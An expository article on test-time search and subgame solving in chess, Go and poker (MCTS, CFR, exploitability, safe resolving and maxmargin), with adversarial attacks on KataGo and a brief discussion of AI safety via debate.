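# Test-time search and subgame solving as routes to near-equilibrium play, and whether reasoning in AI debates could do the same work

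## Games, equilibria and exploitability

Test-time search is computation that a game-playing program does during a game to choose a better move, by examining how play might continue from the current position. Programs for chess, Go and poker use it because their initial strategies are imperfect. A poker program may start with a rough plan for every hand it could hold and every bet it could face, but a clever opponent could find and exploit the plan's mistakes. During a hand, the program can devote its computation to that hand alone. More search generally strengthens play in chess and Go. But in poker, where each player holds cards that the other cannot see, the most natural way of searching can make the program easier to beat. Researchers have developed search methods that provably avoid this.

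A similar question arises about debate, a proposal for supervising AI systems in which two of them argue before a weaker judge. Training will at best make these systems good at this game. Language models can also use inference-time reasoning, which is further computation before they answer, such as writing out a chain of thought or sampling many answers and choosing one. This might bring a debater or a judge closer to perfect play, as search can for a poker program. It might also share search's pitfall of sometimes making a player easier to beat. Answering this requires precise definitions of "perfect play" and "easier to beat", which game theory provides.

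### A game with a hidden move

In rock-paper-scissors both players move at once, but nothing changes if one of them moves first in secret. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, draws this version of the game as a tree. The first player's choice makes three branches, and the second player's choice splits each into three more, giving nine endings. The winner gets 1, the loser gets −1, and both get 0 for a tie. A tree like this, which records who moves at each position, which moves are legal and what each player gets at the end, is an *extensive-form game*. If a game involves dice or cards, chance counts as an extra player with fixed probabilities. Rock-paper-scissors is also *zero-sum*, meaning that whatever one player gains, the other loses.

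The second player has to choose without knowing which of three positions the game is in. Those three positions form an *information set*, the set of all positions a player cannot tell apart given what that player has seen. A *strategy* assigns a probability to each move at each of the player's information sets. The second player's strategy cannot prescribe paper after rock and scissors after paper, because the second player doesn't know which move the first player made.

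A *public state* is the set of positions that look the same to an outside observer who sees only public events. In rock-paper-scissors the observer knows as little as the second player does, so the public state contains the same three positions as that player's information set. The two sets differ in two-player Texas hold'em, where each player begins with two private cards. *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (Johanson, 2013) counts 1,624,350 ways to deal these cards, all of which look alike to an observer and so belong to one public state. A player who looks at her own two cards can narrow the possible deals to 1,225, which make up her information set.

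Now take a first player with a weakness for rock, who plays it half the time and plays paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who knows this can work out what each reply earns on average:

| Reply | Wins | Loses | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Paper | 1/2 | 1/4 | +1/4 |
| Scissors | 1/4 | 1/2 | −1/4 |

Paper is the *best response*, the strategy that earns the most against a fixed strategy of the other player. Calculating it requires the odds of the three positions in the information set, which depend on how the first player behaved earlier. A chess player can ignore how the current position came about, but in games with hidden information, such as poker, this dependence on earlier play makes search difficult.

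A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by switching alone. At equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors, both players choose at random, playing each move a third of the time. The randomness is needed because a player who always makes the same move will lose every round to an opponent who has noticed. In games with no hidden information, as Schmid points out, there is always an optimal strategy that doesn't use randomness.

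*Exploitability* measures how far a strategy falls short of this standard. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, define it for two-player zero-sum games as how much worse a strategy does against a best response than an equilibrium strategy would:

$$\text{exp}(\sigma_i) = u_i(\sigma^*) - u_i(\sigma_i, BR(\sigma_i))$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is player $i$'s strategy, $BR(\sigma_i)$ is the opponent's best response to it, $\sigma^*$ is an equilibrium and $u_i$ is player $i$'s average payoff. At equilibrium the first player earns 0. Against paper the rock-lover earns −1/4, so the exploitability is 1/4 of a point per round. For a player who always chooses rock it is 1. (Some authors, Schmid among them, average the figure over both players' strategies, which matters when comparing published numbers.)

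### What low exploitability guarantees

In 1928 John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem, which states that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a *value*, a payoff that one player can guarantee whatever the other does, and that the other can prevent them from exceeding. An equilibrium strategy guarantees the value, and if a game has several equilibria, it does not matter which one the player picks.

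If a strategy has exploitability $\epsilon$, then no opponent can push the player's average payoff more than $\epsilon$ below the value of the game, even with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the strategy. If the two players swap seats after each game, the advantages of the seats cancel, so a player with exploitability $\epsilon$ in both seats loses at most $\epsilon$ per game on average, and a perfect equilibrium player cannot lose on average. This guarantee depends on there being two players with exactly opposed interests. It does not hold in general for games with more players or payoffs that do not cancel.

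The guarantee is also modest, because equilibrium play protects against losses but may not exploit an opponent's mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, an equilibrium player breaks even on average against an opponent who always chooses rock, although playing paper would win every round.

For the same reason, winning matches is poor evidence of low exploitability. Match records measure how a strategy does against the opponents it happened to meet. Against someone who always chooses scissors, the rock-lover wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 1/4, while an equilibrium player would gain nothing on average. A tournament full of scissors players would therefore rank the exploitable strategy above the unexploitable one. Results can also run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, so that a ranking depends on who entered. But exploitability also misses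 some differences in skill. Schmid observes that a strong chess program with one losing line has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns. The first program is clearly the better player, though its advantage is small against an opponent who is looking for that line.

### Computing a strategy in advance

A few lines of algebra give the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, but poker is too large to solve this way. In limit hold'em, where the rules fix the size of every bet, Johanson counts about $1.4 \times 10^{13}$ information sets for the two-player game, after merging hands that differ only in the naming of suits. In no-limit hold'em, a player may bet almost any whole number of dollars up to everything they have. With the $20,000 stacks that the Annual Computer Poker Competition used from 2010, the count is about $6.4 \times 10^{161}$, or $2.8 \times 10^{160}$ after the same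 merging. Researchers essentially solved the limit game in 2015, but a standard solver for the no-limit game would need some $10^{138}$ yottabytes of memory (a yottabyte is a trillion terabytes).

So programmers use an *abstraction*, a smaller version of the game that keeps as much of its strategic character as possible. In poker, an abstraction treats similar hands as one and allows only a few of the thousands of possible bet sizes. The program solves the abstraction, then plays the real game by mapping each situation to its nearest counterpart in the abstraction. Brown and Sandholm call the resulting strategy a *blueprint*, and also use the word more broadly for any approximate solution of the whole game that later computation can refine.

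The usual method for solving the abstraction is counterfactual regret minimization, or CFR, which Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues (2007), in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, introduced and used on poker abstractions with as many as $10^{12}$ states. It builds on a simple learning rule called *regret matching*, which Neller and Lanctot (2013), in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, credit to Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell. After each round the player asks how much more each move would have earned than the move actually made. The running total of these differences is the *regret* $R(a)$ for move $a$. In the next round the player picks moves in proportion to their positive regrets:

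$$p(a) = \frac{\max(R(a), 0)}{\sum_b \max(R(b), 0)}$$

If no regret is positive, the player can choose at random.

*Algorithms in Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) works through three rounds of rock-paper-scissors. In the first, the player chooses rock and loses to paper, earning −1. Paper would have tied, which is 1 better, and scissors would have won, which is 2 better. The regrets for rock, paper and scissors are now (0, 1, 2), and the player chooses the next move in proportion to these regrets, with probabilities (0, 1/3, 2/3). Suppose the player then chooses scissors and the opponent plays rock. Rock would have been 1 better and paper 2 better, so the total regrets become (1, 3, 2) and the probabilities (1/6, 1/2, 1/3). In the third round the player chooses rock and beats scissors. Paper would have earned 2 less and scissors 1 less, which brings the totals to (1, 1, 1) and the probabilities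 to a third each. The totals are equal because the opponent has now played every move once.

To compute an equilibrium, a program runs this rule for both players against each other. The *average* of the strategies over all rounds converges, but the strategy in any single round may keep swinging back and forth. *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2019) notes that in most variants of CFR it never settles. If each player's average regret (total regret divided by the number of rounds) is at most $\epsilon$, then neither player can gain more than $2\epsilon$ by deviating from the pair of average strategies. Regret matching makes the average regret shrink at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds, so halving the guaranteed error takes four times as many rounds. According to *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018), CFR converges much faster in practice.

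Rock-paper-scissors has one decision per player, whereas a poker strategy covers a vast number of connected decisions. CFR handles this by keeping a separate regret total for every move at every information set $I$. On each pass through the game tree, the amount it adds for move $a$ is

$$r(I,a) = \pi_{-i}(I)\,\bigl(v(I,a) - v(I)\bigr)$$

The bracket is the regret for move $a$ at $I$, which is the value of making that move minus the value of what the current strategy does there. The factor $\pi_{-i}(I)$ is the probability that chance and the opponent would let play reach $I$ if the player were trying to get there. The regret is called counterfactual because it is calculated as if the player were trying to reach $I$. Suppose raising would have earned 2 chips more than the current mix of moves, in a spot that chance and the opponent would let play reach one time in ten. The pass then adds 0.2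 to the regret for raising. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret over the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets at the separate information sets. Regret matching can therefore run at each information set independently, and the average strategies still approach an equilibrium.

However, they approach an equilibrium of the game that CFR is solving, which for a blueprint is the abstraction. An opponent in the real game can make bets that the abstraction leaves out. If the abstraction contains bets of 10,000 and 15,000 chips and the opponent bets 12,000, the program has to respond as if it faced one of those two bets, and it gets the odds wrong. Schmid reports measurements of the resulting exploitability that Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling published in 2017. They built a simple opponent that looks only two actions ahead and set it against strong no-limit programs.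 Its winnings are a lower bound on exploitability, since a true best response would win at least as much. At its most successful settings, it won about 4,700 thousandths of a big blind per hand from Hyperborean, 4,000 from Slumbot and 3,300 from Act1 (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). A player who folds every hand loses only 750, so all three programs were several times more exploitable than that player, even though any of them would beat it.

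Another test in the same set suggests that the limited set of actions is the cause. One program distinguished every hand, but its abstraction included only four actions: fold, call, a pot-sized bet and an all-in bet. Its opponent lost money when restricted to those four actions, but won about 2,400 per hand when it could choose among 56 bet sizes. Larger abstractions tend to produce stronger players in practice, but they do not always lower exploitability in the full game.

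No program can prepare in detail for $10^{161}$ decisions, but a single hand of poker involves only a few of them. With test-time search, the program can build a finer model of the part of the game it has reached during play, including the 12,000-chip bet it has just seen, and solve that model. Libratus, which defeated top human players at two-player no-limit hold'em, refined its blueprint this way.

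### Debate as a game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems on a zero-sum game of argument. Two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge, who may be unable to answer the question alone, decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. Each debater's reward depends only on winning. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that holds, the hope is that in every Nash equilibrium both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can, and that training by self-play will come close to such an equilibrium. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives a formal version of this hope, in which a debate protocol succeeds if every equilibrium of its game leads to correct answers on almost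 all questions. Both versions concern equilibria, which a trained debater, like a blueprint, can at best approximate. Irving and colleagues expected debate to be necessary only in training, after which a system could simply state its answer, but they allowed that systems might simulate debates at test time to strengthen their answers.

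## How search improves play when nothing is hidden

### Solving a position on its own

In chess and Go, both players see the whole board, so every information set contains a single position, and the best move depends only on what can follow from that position. The same is true of any game in which players take turns and see everything, which may include a debate where every statement is public.

A program can therefore solve a position by *backward induction*, also known as the minimax algorithm. It works back from the possible endings, giving each position the value of the best move for the player whose turn it is. Suppose White has two moves. After the first, Black can choose between winning and losing. After the second, Black can choose between drawing and losing. If a White win scores 1, a draw 0 and a Black win −1, the first move is worth −1 to White and the second is worth 0, so White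 should play the second. The calculation uses only the tree below the current position, which is that position's *subgame*. With hidden information, this tree is not enough because earlier play also matters.

Even in open games, solutions to separate positions have to fit together. Suppose a player can take a draw at once or play on to a second position, where one move draws and another loses. A strategy that takes the draw at once is optimal even if it would blunder in the second position, because it never reaches that position. A strategy that plays on and then draws is also optimal. But a program that mixed the two strategies could play on and then blunder, and it would lose. Schmid uses a game of this kind to show that a program can follow some equilibrium at every decision and still be highly exploitable. Backward induction avoids the problem by finding the best move in every position,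 including those that good players would never reach.

Chess and Go are too large for a program to search to the end from most positions. Alpha-beta pruning, which skips branches that cannot affect the result, at best reduces the number of positions searched to its square root. Programs therefore stop after some number of moves and estimate the value of each position they reach. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched up to 330 million positions per second and based its estimates on about 8,000 features of chess positions. If the estimates were exact, looking one move ahead would be enough for perfect play.

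### Monte Carlo tree search

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), learns its estimates by playing against itself and also uses what it has learned to decide where to search. Its method, *Monte Carlo tree search*, is close to that of its predecessor AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, described in October 2017. A neural network takes a position $s$ and outputs a probability $P(s,a)$ for each move $a$, called its *prior*, and a value $v$ between −1 and 1, which estimates the result for the player to move. The program then runs many *simulations*, each with four steps:

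1. *Selection.* Starting from the current position, the program moves down the tree. At each position it takes the move with the highest $Q(s,a) + U(s,a)$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the average value that earlier simulations found after that move, and
$$U(s,a) = c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$
Here $N(s,a)$ is the number of earlier simulations that took the move and $c$ is a constant. This rule is a version of *PUCT*. The bonus $U$ favours moves that have a high prior and few visits.
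2. *Expansion.* When the program reaches a position outside the tree, it adds the position, with zero visits and a $Q$ of zero for each of its moves.
3. *Evaluation.* The network supplies the priors and the value of the new position. If the game has ended there, the program uses the actual result.
4. *Backup.* The program goes back along the path, adding one to each move's visit count and including the new value in each average. It reverses the sign for the opponent's moves, since a good result for one player is bad for the other.

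After the last simulation, the program plays the move with the most visits rather than the one with the highest average, because a move with few visits could have a high average by luck. A move collects many visits only if its average stays high over repeated simulations.

An invented example shows how this can overturn the network's first choice. The network gives move A a prior of 0.8 and move B a prior of 0.2, and $c$ is 1. All values are from the point of view of the player choosing between A and B. The network gives the position after A a value of 0.2, but the opponent has a reply that wins a piece and lowers the value to −0.8. The player's best answer to that reply raises the value only to −0.6. Every position the search examines after B has a value of 0.2. In the first simulation both moves score zero, and the program breaks the tie by choosing A, which has the higher prior.

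| Simulation | $Q+U$ for A | $Q+U$ for B | Move explored | Value found | Total visits (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | A | 0.2 | 1, 0 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | A | −0.8 | 2, 0 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.28 | B | 0.2 | 2, 1 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.37 | B | 0.2 | 2, 2 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.33 | B | 0.2 | 2, 3 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.31 | B | 0.2 | 2, 4 |
| 7 | 0.35 | 0.30 | A | −0.6 | 3, 4 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.31 | B | 0.2 | 3, 5 |

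The second simulation finds the strong reply, which lowers A's average to −0.3. The search then switches to B, but A's bonus grows while A goes unvisited, and by the seventh simulation it is large enough that the search tries A again and confirms the problem. After eight simulations B has five visits to A's three, and the program plays B.

Real searches are much longer. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, December 2018) shows one from AlphaZero's game against Stockfish, a leading chess program, with snapshots from 100 simulations to a million. The search examined one pawn advance, 30.c6, but AlphaZero eventually played another, 30.d5.

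### Training the network to imitate the search

In the example, the network's probabilities for A and B were 80% and 20%, while the shares of visits were 37.5% and 62.5%. The AlphaGo Zero paper describes search as *policy improvement*, because the probabilities that come out of it usually pick much stronger moves than the network's own. Training uses this improvement as a lesson. The program plays against itself, searching before every move, and stores the visit shares $\pi$ for each position along with the game's final result $z$. It then adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the loss

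$$l = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + \lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $p_a$ is the network's probability for move $a$. The first term is small when the network predicts the winner correctly. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities match the search's: in the example it starts at 1.09 and would fall to 0.66 if the network learned to give A 37.5% and B 62.5%. The last term discourages large parameters. With the updated network, the next search starts from better priors and values, so it produces better moves for the network to imitate in turn.

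AlphaGo Zero used 1,600 simulations per move in training, which took about 0.4 seconds. In its first run, it played 4.9 million games against itself over three days, starting from random moves. It then won all 100 games against AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A new network was used to generate self-play games only if it won more than 55% of its test games against the current best network. AlphaZero dropped this test and updated a single network continually (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

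The loop depends on the network's values being informative. At the start of training they are close to random, which can bias what the network learns, as Wang, Preuss and Plaat (2020) point out in *Warm-Start AlphaZero Self-Play Search Enhancements*. The three researchers tried several methods, including replacing or supplementing the early values with the results of random games played to the end, and obtained stronger players on small boards in Othello, Connect Four and Gobang.

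Improving against oneself also does not always lead to an equilibrium. Schmid gives an example of a game without hidden information in which two players switch forever between bad strategies, even though each switch is a best response to the opponent's last strategy. This can happen because a best response need not include good moves in positions that the current opponent never reaches. If every best response included good moves in those positions too, the process would reach optimal play in any game without hidden information.

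### How much search adds

The 2017 AlphaGo Zero tests measured the contribution of search by entering the network in a tournament without it. This player chose the move with the highest prior probability. Its *Elo rating* was 3,055, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. That was slightly below AlphaGo Fan (3,144), the version that beat the European champion in 2015. With search, at five seconds per move, the same network reached 5,185, above both AlphaGo Lee (3,739) and AlphaGo Master (4,858), which had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. Taken literally, the 2,130-point gap means that the network without search would win about one game in 200,000 against the same network with search, though ratings this far apart depend on results against players rated in between.

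More training can also make a program stronger, so a developer with limited computing power has to decide how to divide it between training and search. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much of one can substitute for the other in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. An existing program, MoHex, plays Hex perfectly on boards up to 9×9, which gave Jones a fixed standard for comparison. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks of different sizes, always with searches of 64 positions, then tested some of them on the 9×9 board with searches of 1 to 512 positions. Each network's playing strength followed an S-shaped curve, rising with more search and then levelling off.

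Jones found that ten times more training compute could replace about fifteen times as much test-time compute at the same playing strength. If a program needed 150 units of search to reach some rating, a program with ten times the training would need about 10. The exchange stops when the search is down to a single position, because it cannot be reduced further. Jones had expected improving play to take much less compute at test time than in training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. His explanation is that search has to improve play only in the position at hand, while training has to improve it across all the positions that might arise. Search may therefore be the better use of compute for a system that plays very few games, and training for one that plays millions.

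Later work supports the regularity of these curves more strongly than it supports the exchange rate. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fitted a different formula to Jones's measurements and accurately predicted the effect of larger searches from smaller ones. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites work by Neumann and Gros that found similar gains from training compute in Connect Four and Pentago. Those gains come from training, so they don't show whether the rate of fifteen to ten holds outside Hex.

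### What more search guarantees

With unlimited simulations, the search described above converges to the minimax move in any finite game, provided that the network gives no move a prior of exactly zero. A neglected move's bonus grows without limit as visits to the other moves accumulate, so the program keeps returning to every move, and its tree eventually contains every ending with its true score. In the positions just before the endings, inferior moves receive a shrinking share of the visits, so the average value of each position approaches the value of its best move. The same argument then applies one level higher, and so on up to the current position. In the example with moves A and B, if the averages stayed at −0.4 and 0.2, A would receive about 130 of the first 10,000 visits and about 1,300 of the first million. A poor network would slow the convergence without changing the final result.

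No such guarantee covers a finite search with a learned evaluation. Larger searches usually help in practice, but Schmid notes that they may not when values are approximate. For example, the network may give a crucial reply a very low prior. Suppose a reply that would refute a move has a prior of 0.001, $c$ is 1, and the opponent's usual reply has an average value of 0.1 for the opponent. An untried reply starts with $Q$ at zero, so its bonus must make up a difference of more than 0.1, which takes over 10,000 visits to that position. Until then, the search will keep rating the move as sound. Ordinary opponents may never find the refutation either, but an opponent who looks for such gaps might find it.

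### Searching harder against an attacker

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to find such gaps in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. These programs could query KataGo's network on any position and used it to predict KataGo's moves. They learned to exploit KataGo without learning to play Go well, and human amateurs could beat them.

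The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. After the researchers blocked this trick with a fixed rule, a second attacker learned to capture a large ring of KataGo's stones, in what became known as the cyclic attack. The effect of search on the two attacks was very different:

| Attack | KataGo version | KataGo's search per move | Attacker's win rate |
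|---|---|---|---|
| Early pass | Original | None | 99.9% |
| Early pass | Original | 8 visits | 15% |
| Cyclic | With passing rule | None | 100% |
| Cyclic | With passing rule | 4,096 visits | 95.7% |
| Cyclic | Original | 10 million visits | 72% |

A few visits were nearly enough to stop the first attack, probably because a search that looks just past the two passes finds a lost game. The attacker's win rate at 8 visits rose to 88% when it simulated KataGo's search exactly, but this took much more computation. The cyclic attack kept working against far more search. The researchers estimate that KataGo at 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best humans, yet it won fewer than one game in twenty against this attack. About 2,400 times more search lowered the attacker's win rate only to 72%. That figure comes from the version without the passing rule, but the two versions were about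 equally strong in ordinary play. Like the poker measurements, these win rates are only lower bounds on the program's weakness.

Wang and colleagues compare their results with an attack by Timbers and colleagues on a replica of AlphaZero, where 800 visits lowered the attacker's win rate from 90% to 65%.

From December 2022, KataGo's developers trained it against the cyclic attack by starting a small fraction of its self-play games from positions typical of that attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the strongest network from the end of 2023, after a year of this training, and found a new attack in which KataGo repeatedly gives away two stones. The new attack won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits per move, but it held up less well than the cyclic attacks when KataGo searched more.

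## Unsafe and safe subgame solving

In a game with hidden information, players don't know the exact position, so a *subgame* has to include every position they may be in. In poker it covers all the deals that fit the bets and face-up cards so far, and everything that can follow from them. Even the whole subgame may not contain enough information to solve it. Brown and Sandholm show why with a small game called Coin Toss.

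### Coin Toss

Coin Toss is a zero-sum game between a holder and a guesser. The holder flips a fair coin, looks at it, and either sells it or plays on. Selling gives the holder an average of 0.5 points if the coin shows heads and −0.5 if it shows tails. If the holder plays on, the guesser, who cannot see the coin, guesses which side is up. The holder loses 1 point if the guess is right and wins 1 if it is wrong. The guesser may also forfeit, which gives the holder 1 point. Forfeiting is never sensible, but a poor strategy might include it.

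Suppose the guesser says heads with probability $h$, says tails with probability $t$, and otherwise forfeits. Playing on is then worth $1-2h$ to a holder with heads and $1-2t$ to a holder with tails. A holder who knows the guesser's strategy will take the better of selling and playing in each case, for an average of

$$V(h,t) = \tfrac12\max(0.5,\;1-2h) + \tfrac12\max(-0.5,\;1-2t)$$

A holder who always sells earns 0 on average, so the guesser cannot push $V$ below 0. $V$ equals 0 only if $h$ is at least 1/4 and $t$ is at least 3/4, so the guesser's best strategy is to guess heads a quarter of the time and tails three quarters. One passage of the paper swaps these two numbers. Since the value of the game is 0, $V$ is also the guesser's exploitability.

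If the selling prices are swapped, so that tails earns 0.5 and heads loses 0.5, the guesser's best strategy also reverses. The guesser should now say heads three quarters of the time, even though the subgame that begins when the holder plays on has not changed. The selling prices matter because a holder with the lucky side can already sell for a gain, so they will play on only if they expect to earn more. The guesser can therefore let that side win more often and concentrate on the unlucky side.

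### Trusting the blueprint

Suppose a program is improving the guesser's part of a rough blueprint for Coin Toss. In the blueprint, the holder plays on three quarters of the time with heads and half the time with tails. The guesser guesses heads half the time, guesses tails a quarter of the time and forfeits a quarter of the time. Playing on is therefore worth 0 to the holder with heads and 0.5 with tails. The holder's best response is to sell with heads and play on with tails, which earns 0.5 on average, so the blueprint's exploitability is 0.5.

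*Unsafe subgame solving* assumes that both players followed the blueprint up to the current point. Under that assumption, a holder who plays on has heads with probability

$$\frac{\frac12\cdot\frac34}{\frac12\cdot\frac34+\frac12\cdot\frac12}=\frac35$$

The best reply is to guess heads every time, which earns the guesser an average of 0.2 points against a holder who follows the blueprint. But a holder who notices can sell on heads and play on tails, earning 0.5 and 1 respectively. Exploitability therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.75, even though the program solved the subgame exactly.

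This can happen even with a perfect blueprint, as Burch, Johanson and Bowling (2013) show with rock-paper-scissors in *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition*. If the first player chooses each move a third of the time, every reply earns 0 on average, so a program that assumes this when choosing the second player's strategy may settle on rock every time. The first player's rock, paper and scissors, which were each worth 0 under the blueprint, are then worth 0, 1 and −1. The average is still 0, but the first player can switch to paper and win every round.

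The same researchers measured this effect in Leduc hold'em, a research version of poker with six cards and two rounds of betting. They computed an almost exact equilibrium, threw away its second-round strategy, and solved the second round again using the probabilities from the first. With more computation, the exploitability of the combined strategy settled at about 0.080 chips per hand instead of approaching zero.

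Solutions computed separately may also fail to fit together, a problem that backward induction solves in open games. Schmid illustrates this with a version of matching pennies. The first player secretly chooses heads or tails, and chance then publicly announces "left" or "right". The second player wins by matching the first player's choice after "left" and by choosing the opposite after "right". Choosing heads in both cases is an equilibrium strategy for the second player, and so is choosing tails in both. But a program that solves the two cases separately might choose heads after "left" and tails after "right". The first player would then beat it every time by choosing tails.

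### Giving the opponent a way out

Burch and colleagues introduced *resolving*, which drops the assumption about how the opponent behaved and instead limits what the opponent can earn from each information set at the start of the subgame. The limit is the *counterfactual best-response value*, which is what the opponent could earn from that information set by playing optimally against the program's blueprint, assuming the opponent tried to reach that set. In Coin Toss, the limits are 0 for a holder with heads and 0.5 for a holder with tails.

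To enforce the limits, the program solves a *gadget game*, which is the subgame with some extra moves at the start:

1. Chance picks one of the subgame's starting positions. The odds reflect the chance events and the program's own moves that lead there, but leave out the opponent's choices. In Coin Toss, heads and tails are equally likely. The 3/5 from the unsafe calculation has gone, because it depended on how often the holder played on.
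2. The opponent, who knows only what they would know in the real game, can stop or enter. Stopping pays the counterfactual best-response value for that information set, so the holder gets 0 with heads or 0.5 with tails.
3. If the opponent enters, play continues under the normal rules of the subgame.

The program can use any standard equilibrium solver, such as CFR. It uses its own part of the solution in the real game and discards the opponent's part.

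In Coin Toss, the holder can earn an average of 0.25 in the gadget game by always stopping. The guesser can limit the holder to 0.25 by following the blueprint, since entering is then worth no more than stopping. The gadget game's value is therefore 0.25, and any solution must limit the holder to that amount. Always guessing heads is not a solution, because the holder could stop with heads and enter with tails, for an average of 0.5. Likewise, in any subgame, if a strategy made entering worth more than stopping at even one information set, the opponent could enter there, stop everywhere else and earn more than the gadget game's value.

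### Why this is safe

Let $\sigma$ be the program's blueprint and $\sigma'$ the same strategy with a new plan for the subgame. Write $CBV^{\sigma}(I)$ for the opponent's counterfactual best-response value against $\sigma$ at information set $I$. Burch and colleagues proved that, in a two-player zero-sum game where players never forget what they have seen or done,

$$CBV^{\sigma'}(I)\le CBV^{\sigma}(I)\ \text{ for every } I \text{ at the start of the subgame}\;\Longrightarrow\; \text{exp}(\sigma')\le \text{exp}(\sigma)$$

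The proof calculates the opponent's best response against each strategy, working backwards from the end of the game. Each of the opponent's decisions has the value of the best available move. The value of a move is an average over what can happen next, weighted by the probabilities of chance and of the program's own moves. Outside the subgame, these probabilities are the same for $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$, so the two calculations differ only in the values from the subgame. If none of those values is higher for $\sigma'$, then no average or maximum that uses them can be higher either. This holds at every step back to the first move, so a best response to $\sigma'$ earns no more in the whole game than a best response to $\sigma$.

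This argument does not depend on how the opponent played before the subgame. The opponent can change how often they reach it, and with which cards, but the calculation already assumes they make the best choice at every earlier decision.

The theorem also covers a program that solves many subgames separately, and only as they come up. An opponent planning a best response has to consider what the program would do in every subgame, but if each solution stays within its own limits, no value can rise. The limits also prevent the mismatch in Schmid's matching pennies. Under a blueprint that always chooses heads, the first player earns −1 by choosing heads before "left" or tails before "right". The program can keep both values at −1 only by still choosing heads in both cases.

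In practice, both the limits and the solution are approximate. Suppose the limits come from a near-equilibrium in which the opponent could gain at most $\epsilon_S$ at any of the $N$ information sets at the start of the subgame. If the program then solves the gadget game to within $\epsilon_R$, Burch and colleagues show that its exploitability rises by at most $(N-1)\epsilon_S+\epsilon_R$. In Texas hold'em, $N$ can exceed a thousand because the opponent could hold that many different pairs of cards. The bound is therefore too loose to be useful unless the values are very accurate.

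Burch and colleagues designed resolving partly to save memory. A program can discard its strategy for a subgame, keep only the opponent's values, and rebuild an equally safe strategy when it needs one. They also used the idea while solving a game, and estimated that solving limit hold'em this way would take less than 16 gigabytes, compared with more than 200 terabytes to store the complete strategy. However, it would also take far more computing time, which made the calculation impractical at the time.

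Resolving can also improve a rough blueprint. In another Leduc test, the starting strategy came from an abstraction that sometimes treated different face-up cards as the same, and its exploitability was 0.382 chips per hand. Resolving the second round without the abstraction lowered this to between 0.23 and 0.29, while unsafe solving gave 0.39. But in matches against the original strategy, unsafe solving did better by about 0.004 chips per hand.

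### Margins and gifts

Resolving prevents a strategy from getting worse but doesn't guarantee improvement. In the Coin Toss gadget game, every strategy with $h\ge 1/2$ and $t\ge 1/4$ is a solution. One is the blueprint, which forfeits a quarter of the time. Another guesses heads and tails equally often and has an exploitability of 0.25. Resolving has no criterion for choosing the second over the blueprint.

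Moravcik, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *Refining Subgames in Large Imperfect Information Games*, addressed this by maximizing the improvement. They define a *margin*, which is how much less the opponent can earn from an information set after the program has solved the subgame:

$$M(I)=CBV^{\sigma}(I)-CBV^{\sigma'}(I)$$

Resolving only ensures that no margin is negative, while *maxmargin* solving makes the smallest margin as large as possible. In its gadget game, the opponent chooses which information set to start from, and the program subtracts that set's old value from all the payoffs. The opponent will pick the set where the program has improved least, so the program has to improve everywhere.

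In Coin Toss, the margins are $2h-1$ for heads and $2t-\frac12$ for tails. Both equal 1/4 when the guesser says heads 5/8 of the time and tails 3/8. A holder with heads will still sell for 0.5, and a holder with tails can now earn only 0.25 by playing, so exploitability falls to 0.375.

A theorem from the same work gives a lower bound on this fall. If the opponent's best response to the new strategy enters the subgame through an information set with a positive margin, exploitability drops by at least the margin times the probability that chance and the program's own moves allow the opponent to reach that set. Here the best response enters with tails, which comes up half the time, so the drop is at least $\frac12\times\frac14=\frac18$. The actual drop, from 0.5 to 0.375, is exactly $\frac18$.

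Schmid reports each method's average margin on Nyx, a strong no-limit hold'em program, in about 2,000 subgames from the last round of betting. With the big blind set at 100, the average was about 101 for Maxmargin, 9 for resolving and −519 for unsafe solving. A negative margin means that the opponent can earn more than before with at least one hand. It does not measure how much more exploitable the whole program is, because that hand may be rare or the opponent may lose chips by bringing it into the subgame.

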